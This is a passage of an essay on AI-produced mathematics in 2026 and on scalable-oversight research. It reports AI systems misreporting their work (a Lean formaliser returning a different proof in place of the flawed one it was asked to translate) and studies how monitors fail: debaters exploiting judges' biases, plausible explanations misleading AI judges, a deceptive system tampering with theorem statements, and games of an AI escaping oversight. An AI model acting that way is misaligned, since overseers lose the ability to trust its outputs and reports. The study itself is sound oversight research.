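A person can easily accept sole responsibility for a result but may be unable to carry it out. CNA reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis while working with its model Claude. The solution is roughly 250,000 pages long and would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. The mathematician could accept the blame if the proof were wrong, but he could not vouch for every step from his own reading. This resembles the third arrangement that Koskinen rejects, in which a person answers for an AI system whose workings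 they cannot see.

The second appeal came on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a letter. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

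Tao and the other medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists think companies that use such problems to show off their models are disrupting this process, because they often announce solutions in a rush, without time to explain the new ideas or credit earlier work. Mass-produced verdicts of true or false could then "destroy fertile ground". Ideas conceived by AI would become fully part of mathematics only if mathematicians were willing to develop them.

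The medallists accept that AI could help people study and understand mathematics. They ask mathematicians, AI companies and society to deal with the problem urgently, but propose no rules.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticises the medallists for this in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he writes that universities and journals have always rewarded people for producing papers, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for different rewards.

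Sanderson wants mathematicians to earn academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they have for new proofs. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) argues that mathematicians should concentrate on hiring, publishing and teaching, because they have much more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies. According to the summary of his proposals in news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, mathematicians should judge every paper as if AI had helped with it, authors should explain why their results are interesting, and hiring committees should give less weight to publication lists and more to conversations with candidates. A conversation tests understanding better than a written explanation does, because an AI system could have written the explanation.

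### Whether standards of understanding have always changed

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to look less convincing over time. In his reply, also in Proofs and Prompts, he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has kept changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to algebraic symbols, and later to computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. They routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and Nguyen thinks they can build on machine-checked proofs in the same way.

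The classification is only partly comparable to an AI proof. No one understood all of it, but its authors understood their own parts, so a reader could ask whoever wrote the part in question. An AI proof may have no part that any person has understood. The classification does give some support to the medallists' worry. Calegari points out, as news.at reports, that interest in the area fell once the proof was complete, even though rich questions remained.

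Nguyen also compares famous mathematical problems to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now something anyone can do with GPS. A sailor only needs to know where the ship is, but the engineers who keep GPS working have to understand it, and research mathematicians are more like the engineers. If AI systems also took over that work, mathematicians could become more like sailors, but they would depend on AI to extend and repair mathematics as well as to use it.

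Nguyen's more basic claim is that understanding is in some sense a luxury. Nature is full of things people do not understand, and a true theorem can be useful even if no one understands it. *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, in the Hindustan Times, also says it is hard to argue that the extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off. This is a fair point about any single theorem. The medallists worry more about what people will stop doing once theorems are plentiful. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25, told the reporter that airdropping someone onto the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

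The economist Joshua Gans (2026) makes a more ordinary comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling*. He remembers going to the library for one book and finding a better one beside it on the shelf. People who search online have lost that, but he has not been inside a library for decades, so he evidently thinks searching online is worth the loss.

Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign for a different reason. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a very important means, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problem-solving as the means. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics, and he did not want to suggest that many mathematicians, including himself, have the wrong temperament. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access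 to models but has never paid him. He has not signed the Leiden Declaration either. According to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, he objects to its reserving credit and responsibility for humans.

His reply shows that mathematicians disagree about whether understanding is the goal. It does not make the loss of understanding less likely, and may suggest that the loss is more likely. If people value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, they have less reason to seek it once AI can solve the problems without it. Gowers has seen something like this himself. His group at Cambridge studied how people find proofs so that computers could find them too, and language models removed one of the main motivations for that work, though he still finds the question very interesting.

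### Does the view forbid reliance?

Under a strict version of this view, people would never act on an answer they do not understand. Hardly anyone could live by this, since patients could not follow their doctors' advice and mathematicians could not use the four-colour theorem. Peter Scholze, another of the medallists, comes close to following it in his own work. In a statement quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he says that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-written text. He does not present these habits there as a rule for everyone.

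A more plausible version requires only that somebody understands. Hardwig's particle physicists met this condition as a group, although none of them understood the whole experiment. A still weaker version lets people use an answer that nobody understands yet, as long as some of them are trying to understand it. This version fits the Leiden Declaration and the medallists' letter best, since neither forbids the use of AI.

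The weakest version needs some limit on how long "yet" can last. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers on a single day in October 2026. If a group of specialists needed three months to understand each one, 700 papers would take 175 groups a full year, and more would arrive in the meantime. Mathematicians would have to choose which papers to study first. It would make sense to start with results that other work depends on, because an error in one would spread to that work and be hard to find for people who did not understand the result. They could leave an isolated result alone for years with little harm. Nguyen and his opponents could probably agree on this much, since he welcomes AI proofs partly because mathematicians then have to decide what is worth understanding.

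AI systems could also help to clear the backlog by explaining their proofs. The view allows this, since it requires people to understand and they can do that with help, as students do. People would still have to test whether they had understood the explanation or only enjoyed it.

### An answer that would save lives

Suppose an AI system proposes a treatment for a disease that kills 1,000 people a month. A careful trial shows that it would save 90% of them, but nobody knows why it works, and finding out would take two years. If doctors waited until then to use it, about 21,600 people whom it could have saved would die. None of the four reasons for valuing understanding comes close to justifying that delay. Doctors were right to use aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

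The trial shows that the treatment works for patients like those who took part, but knowing how it works would help doctors predict whether it is safe for children or alongside another drug, and what to try if it stops working. Doctors should therefore treat patients now and keep studying the treatment. Those who ran the trial can answer for its results, even if no one can answer for the AI system's reasoning. Patients can assess the results and refuse the treatment, so their consent does not depend on knowing the mechanism.

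In this example, most of the evidence comes from the trial. Suppose instead that the system proposes a plan for stopping a new epidemic, and a government has a week to decide whether to adopt it. The government cannot test the plan first, citizens cannot opt out, and the system's record may come from very different problems. Officials who understood the plan could at least see which assumptions it depended on and whether those were true of their country. Without that understanding, they would have much less evidence that the plan was good. They might still have to follow it if every alternative looked worse, but they should first work out what signs in the first few weeks would suggest it was failing, and how they would stop it.

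## What a machine-checked proof establishes: the AI mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians who get a proof from an AI system can have a computer check every step, whereas a government that gets an epidemic plan from one has little to check it against. If checking can ever free people from having to trust an AI system, it should do so in mathematics. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI released AI proofs of hundreds of results, many of them on problems that had been open for decades, and computers had checked a good number of the proofs.

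### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. To formalise a theorem, a person or an AI system writes the necessary definitions, then the statement, then the proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the definitions and the earlier steps. If they all do, the code *compiles*. For example, a Lean proof that 8,051 is not prime could give the factors 83 and 97, and the kernel would work out their product.

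Nobody has to trust the large, complicated programs that may have helped write the proof, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Experts can read the kernel's code, and programmers have written independent checkers that can recheck the same proof. Lean therefore comes very close to the sound check that the theory of certificates requires. It has two obvious loopholes, since an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, but anyone can have Lean report whether a theorem depends on either.

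People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the crucial part of the checking. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In a simple case of its example, a textbook author defines *n* as the smallest natural number, counting from 0, for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers, then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always solve the equation, so *r* isn't a number and the remark has no meaning.

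An AI system could still get the remark accepted by Lean. Lean's library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so *n* would be 0, *r* would be 1, and the identity would be true. Every step would be correct, but the theorem would not be about what the author described.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program could always tell which texts of this kind make sense, not even one that could determine whether every other program halts. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics. People can still check a particular theorem, because they only have to read its statement and the definitions behind it, which are often far shorter than the proof. Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the statement takes only a few.

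### The Navier–Stokes proof

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a *singularity*, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI system had proved that singularities can form.

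OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's account of the work. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They used a new internal model, still in training, to run groups of AI agents on all the problems that were still open. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that smooth motion never breaks down, and others tried to prove that it can.

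In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's published prices.

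The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it speeds up. Its core shrinks fast enough to keep the total energy finite. Some terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force on the fluid stays smooth.

According to Quanta Magazine, the agents relied heavily on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a singularity by adding up infinitely many layers of smooth flow. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force, but the sum of these forces was not smooth, so the construction did not qualify for the prize. The AI proof gave a version in which the total force is smooth.

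That outside force shows why people have to read the statement of a theorem closely. Proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D, can win the prize. Under A and B, smooth motion never breaks down in a fluid with no outside force. Under C and D, it can break down when some smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which is enough for the problem as the Clay Institute posed it (OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize). But the theorem does not settle whether a fluid with no outside force can form a singularity, and someone who had heard only that the equations "break down" would not know this.

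### Accepted but not understood

The written proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, few mathematicians had learned anything from it, although few believed it was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct because the Lean code had compiled. He also said the paper "is not written for humans" and complained that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford, one of the Fields medallists who had signed the letter about AI and understanding, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper.

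Mathematicians were right to accept the theorem on this evidence. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but nobody had to trust the company, because anyone could download the code and run it. The problem was also famous enough that many experts knew what the formal statement should be. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled that it had been solved. Human readers alone would not have given as much assurance as quickly. Mathematicians believed Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for over a decade, though it was much shorter and far easier to read.

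In September 2026, mathematicians had a more thorough check of the Navier–Stokes theorem than anyone had of the four-colour theorem in 1976, but they understood less well why it is true. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem could at least grasp its plan.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

Bastounis and colleagues showed in October that Lean had not checked the 166 pages of OpenAI's paper, although OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

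People use "autoformalisation", or formalisation by AI, for two different tasks. In the first, the AI system is given a correct Lean statement of the theorem and a written proof. It succeeds if it produces any Lean proof that compiles, whether or not this follows the written one. The second task, *faithful translation*, is much harder, because the system has to carry over every definition, intermediate result and argument in a text without changing its meaning. A Lean proof that compiles shows that the theorem is true, but only a faithful translation can show that the written proof is right.

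Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it:

1. The polynomial equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².
2. Both factors are at least 0 when *x* is at least −1.
3. So their product is at least 0 too.

Step 1 is false because the polynomial is 1 when *x* is 0, but the product is −1. Step 2 is false because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model instead returned a correct proof using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but someone who thought it had accepted the original argument would have gone on believing a false factorisation.

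They also gave the model a correct proof about symmetric matrices, and it returned a different correct proof. Both outcomes are to be expected from a system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing that step.

Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. One intermediate result in OpenAI's paper limits how much smoothness can be lost in an operation that reverses a certain kind of differentiation. The paper's version needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the input to control the first *m* derivatives of the output. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion.

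The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break the input into waves of different frequencies and add up what each wave contributes to the output:

- Every derivative of the input that is under control makes the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* smaller by a factor of about *k*.
- The operation itself takes back one of these factors, and the *m* derivatives of the output take back *m* more.
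- With *m* + 4 derivatives, each wave is therefore left with a contribution of about 1/*k*³.
- The input varies in two dimensions, so about *k* waves have a frequency near *k*, and together they contribute about 1/*k*².
- The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the output is under control.

With only three extra derivatives, the same argument would give the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The Lean proof uses a general result that leaves each wave with 1/*k*⁴, and this requires a fifth derivative. The paper's argument for four extra derivatives looks sound, but Lean did not check it.

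A second mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Both the paper and the Lean code put a limit on the effect of the difference in pressure between the two flows. In the paper, this limit depends only on the size of the difference in speed, while in the Lean code it also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof also takes a different route, which avoids a theorem that the paper cites from earlier work. Bastounis and colleagues write that the two limits are hard to compare.

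They found these mismatches with help from GPT-6 Astra and then slowly checked them by hand. They expect there are more. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI answered that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

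If so, Lean has checked one of the proofs and people are trying to learn from the other. This makes little difference to anyone who only wants to know whether singularities can form, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative result in her own work cannot cite the Lean code in support of it. She has to check the paper's argument herself or wait for referees to do it.

Attempts at faithful translation have a poor record so far. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 500,000 lines of code. It mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations preserved the meaning. According to Meta, the systems had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through the translations and reported that he could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had still accepted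 the code. Bastounis and colleagues point out that experts caught these mistakes quickly, but that catching them will get harder as the code gets longer.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, contained ten results, each with its own Lean proof. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, and many of the results had no Lean proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, then published the results it considered significant, sorted into 372 groups. A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

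About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might be wrong. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

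Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, it was still auditing the manuscripts after publishing them. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the number of others with errors is largely unknown, since nobody could have read 722 research papers in a few days.

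Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a sign error, but it would have been less help with some of the other faults. It rejects a proof when the theorem is missing a condition it needs. However, it accepts a proof of a theorem that an extra condition has made trivial, and it does not check citations.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is more worried about those without a Lean proof. This worry is justified because a wrong proof can make formalisation fail, so errors will tend to collect among the results that nobody has formalised. The success of the checked results therefore doesn't show that the rest are equally reliable, even though the same model produced them all. Suppose that 10 of 100 results are wrong and that Lean confirms 42 of the correct ones. The remaining 58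 then include all 10 wrong results, so about 17% of them are wrong.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn around in. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle of choosing "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis states that the time needed for the hardest puzzles grows at least as fast as *c*ⁿ, for some fixed number *c* greater than 1. If OpenAI's claim is right, there are algorithms that beat any such rate of growth, however close *c* is to 1, though they could still be far too slow for practical use. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released what its model had written on both problems so that experts could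 begin to study it. It did not do the same for the third result.

### Yang–Mills: deciding what the theorem should say

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe all the fundamental forces except gravity. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but nobody had given it a complete mathematical foundation. The Clay Institute's problem has two parts. The first is to construct the theory rigorously, which mathematicians call proving that it exists. The second is to prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first part. Its model's written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines.

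OpenAI gave the material to five physicists, chaired by David Gross, who kept the proof private while they reviewed it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code were standard, and whether the code agreed with the informal account. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the code. Mint reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages.

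This division of work makes sense because a computer can check a million lines of reasoning much better than five physicists can, while the physicists are much better placed to judge whether the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory. But the physicists' part proved difficult. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. Without those tests, a correct Lean proof would have confirmed a theorem weaker than OpenAI's claim.

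Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, thinks the result still falls short. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, written the day after the committee released the code, he notes that the official problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless it is accompanied by a proof that the theory has further properties, such as the mass gap. Woit argues that weak existence is what OpenAI's model proved, and he calls it extremely misleading for the company to claim that it solved part of the prize problem.

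Proving weak existence means showing that something exists without learning much about it. Physicists can approximate the theory on finer and finer grids of points. If the approximations stay within certain bounds, some of them must approach a limit, much as infinitely many points in a box must crowd together somewhere. But this does not show what the limit is like. It could be a much simpler theory, in which particles never affect one another.

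The committee designed its stronger tests to show that the model had constructed the right theory, so they may answer part of this objection. But the model has not proved the mass gap, and physicists can still disagree about whether the properties it did prove are enough to satisfy the official description. The two people who wrote that description have both been favourable. Jaffe is a member of the committee, and Witten told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone", though he guessed that a proof of the mass gap is still far off. Woit's objection remains serious because it rests on the text of the description, not on what Jaffe and Witten think of the result. More checking in Lean would not resolve the dispute, since both sides can accept that every step of the proof is valid.

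Many mathematicians and physicists also objected to the secrecy. The committee defended it by saying that the review before release had been useful, because it found a theorem that was too weak and earlier work that OpenAI's material did not properly credit. But the committee conceded that a group should not set such a policy for itself. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed and with known problems noted. It promised not to delay any more releases before physicists had openly discussed the question.

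Woit published his criticism one day after the code came out, which is an argument for releasing at least the formal statement early. Until then, people outside the committee could only take the word of OpenAI and five physicists. He adds that within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable accounts of the proof, so keeping the written version private no longer achieved much.

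### Whom people still rely on

When a proof compiles in Lean, people no longer need to trust that the AI system got the steps right, whatever the system's motives. They still rely on Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, and on the computer that runs it, but others can repeat the check with different programs and machines. This gives more assurance about a single answer than any record of the system's past successes could.

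A deceptive system could still tamper with the statement, for example by proposing a definition that looks standard but makes the theorem easier to prove. The best protection is for people to write the formal statement themselves before the AI system starts work. For Navier–Stokes, they could work from a 26-year-old description. The Yang–Mills committee had no description that settled what the formal statement should be, and it wrote its stronger tests only after it had the proof.

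Most people cannot judge either statement, so they depend on experts much as Hardwig's layman does. But an expert who understands the Navier–Stokes problem can now vouch for the theorem without being able to follow the proof. Many people understand the problem, and they work for different institutions. Far fewer can judge the statement about Yang–Mills theory, and they do not all agree.

People also still have to settle who deserves credit, because a Lean proof doesn't show whether its ideas are new or borrowed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's tools. He told NPR that he believes OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they published it, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use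 of its products helped to improve its models. Scientific American reports that experts also found that two of the ten results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Outside mathematics, such a check covers much less of what people need to know. A theorem is only the claim that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and axioms, so checking the steps is enough to establish it. A plan for stopping an epidemic also depends on assumptions about the world. Lean could confirm that, in a particular model of the disease, closing schools for three weeks halves infections. The plan could still fail if the model omits the fact that families meet more often when schools are closed. Someone has to judge whether the assumptions are realistic, and a long plan may contain hundreds of them, drawn from more fields than any one person knows.

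## Whether people with AI help can judge work above their own level

Officials judging the assumptions in an epidemic plan could ask a second AI system to look for flaws, or have two systems argue about the plan in front of them. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods like these, in which AI helps people judge AI work that they could not judge alone. Most experiments so far have used questions much smaller than an epidemic plan.

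### How to test a judge

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only if they know the right answers, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. They therefore test it on questions that they can answer and the judge can't. Some studies withhold information from the judge. For example, the judge answers questions about a long text without seeing it, while AI debaters can read it and quote from it. Others use a less skilled judge, such as a person with no training in the subject or a smaller AI model. In *sandwiching*, non-experts work with an AI model, and researchers compare the resulting answers with those of experts.

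Researchers also need a baseline to compare the help with, and a common one is *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many studies the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this can make consultancy look worse than it is, because the adviser may have to argue for an answer it would not have given. Debate can then beat consultancy without being better than ordinary AI advice.

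In experiments where the judge can't see the text, a debate may help only because the debaters find the right passage. An official with the whole epidemic plan on her desk has a different problem. Experiments with less skilled judges come closer to her situation, but someone still has to know the answers, so researchers can't test questions that are beyond every expert. The choice of questions can also leave gaps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used only questions on which two strong AI models disagreed, which provided real disputes to study but excluded mistakes the models share.

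### The first experiments

In early trials in 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results. The debaters could read a text that the judges, both people and weaker AI models, could not see. Debates between stronger models made the judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. This suggested that persuasive skill helps a debater with the right answer more than one with the wrong answer, at least when debaters can quote evidence.

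Kenton and co-authors also tested weak AI judges in 2024, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the quotations.

### People judging debates

Two later studies asked people for their answers before and after they read an AI debate or talked to a single AI adviser. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of their judges started with a false belief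 about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
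| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, judges who read a debate changed their minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, and judges who talked to a single adviser did not. But the judges were still far from reliable. Guessing between Carro and colleagues' two statements would give the right answer half of the time. They collected 507 judgements, about 100 in each of five conditions, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The debate group also started lower than the adviser group. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

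Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, having judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. People who read debates about the statement they were judging were right in 61% of their answers, and in 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could act only on the confident answers, though about a quarter of those would still be wrong.

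*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win judges over without better evidence. In debates about detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. An AI model then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies, or anchoring readers on an early piece of information. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty.

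The rewriting moved verdicts about 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The estimated effect of each technique was in the same direction, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so the average trick of this kind may have a smaller effect. However, a debater trained for a long time to win could find more effective tricks.

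Only 30% of the people asked could say which side had used such a technique. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, against 63% of the others). People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This might mean judges should concentrate on physical evidence, or only that careful readers tend to mention it.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That result is less convincing, because there were only four stories and the speaking order in each never changed. The two stories in which the side with the right answer spoke first may have been easier.

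### Weaker AI systems as judges

People cannot read a debate about every answer an AI system gives, so developers often use AI models as judges. A weaker model judging a stronger one is also a cheap substitute for a person judging a system more capable than they are, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest that it is a poor one. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

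Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels, after instructing some to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 16.5% of the judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer, while only 8.6% of those who were wrong corrected theirs. In panels that mixed several models, 11.1% of the judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer, and 27.8% of those who were wrong corrected theirs. A developer that adds copies of one model to a panel therefore gains little, much as Goldman's novice gains little from experts who follow each other.

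Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged the solution, and was scored on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with input from the solver alone. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

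In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might give an input that should make a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

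Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which accounted for most of the benefit. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so nearly all of it came from one good criticism. This supports the idea that flaws are easier to confirm than to find.

A one-sided explanation can make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that handle both images and text. They rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than ordinary ones, so a system can mislead its judge without trying to deceive it.

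### A wider gap between judge and system

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. The first was debate, with the judge as overseer, and the second was the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. In the third, the overseer looked for a flaw that another model had hidden in a program. In the fourth, it tried to stop an imaginary AI system from escaping its developer.

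They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points higher can expect to win about ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They used the game results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

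- debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- secret flaws in code: 10.0%
- the imaginary escape: 9.4%

Longer chains make each step smaller, but every step has to work. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about half the time. The figure for debate is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing. These estimates are calculated from fitted curves and involve no human judges, so a developer can't use them to determine how safe a real chain would be. But they fall further as the gap widens, and they give no reason to expect that oversight will keep up by itself.

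### Training that makes errors convincing

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train AI systems. For example, they can ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. In 2024, Wen and co-authors showed that this training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

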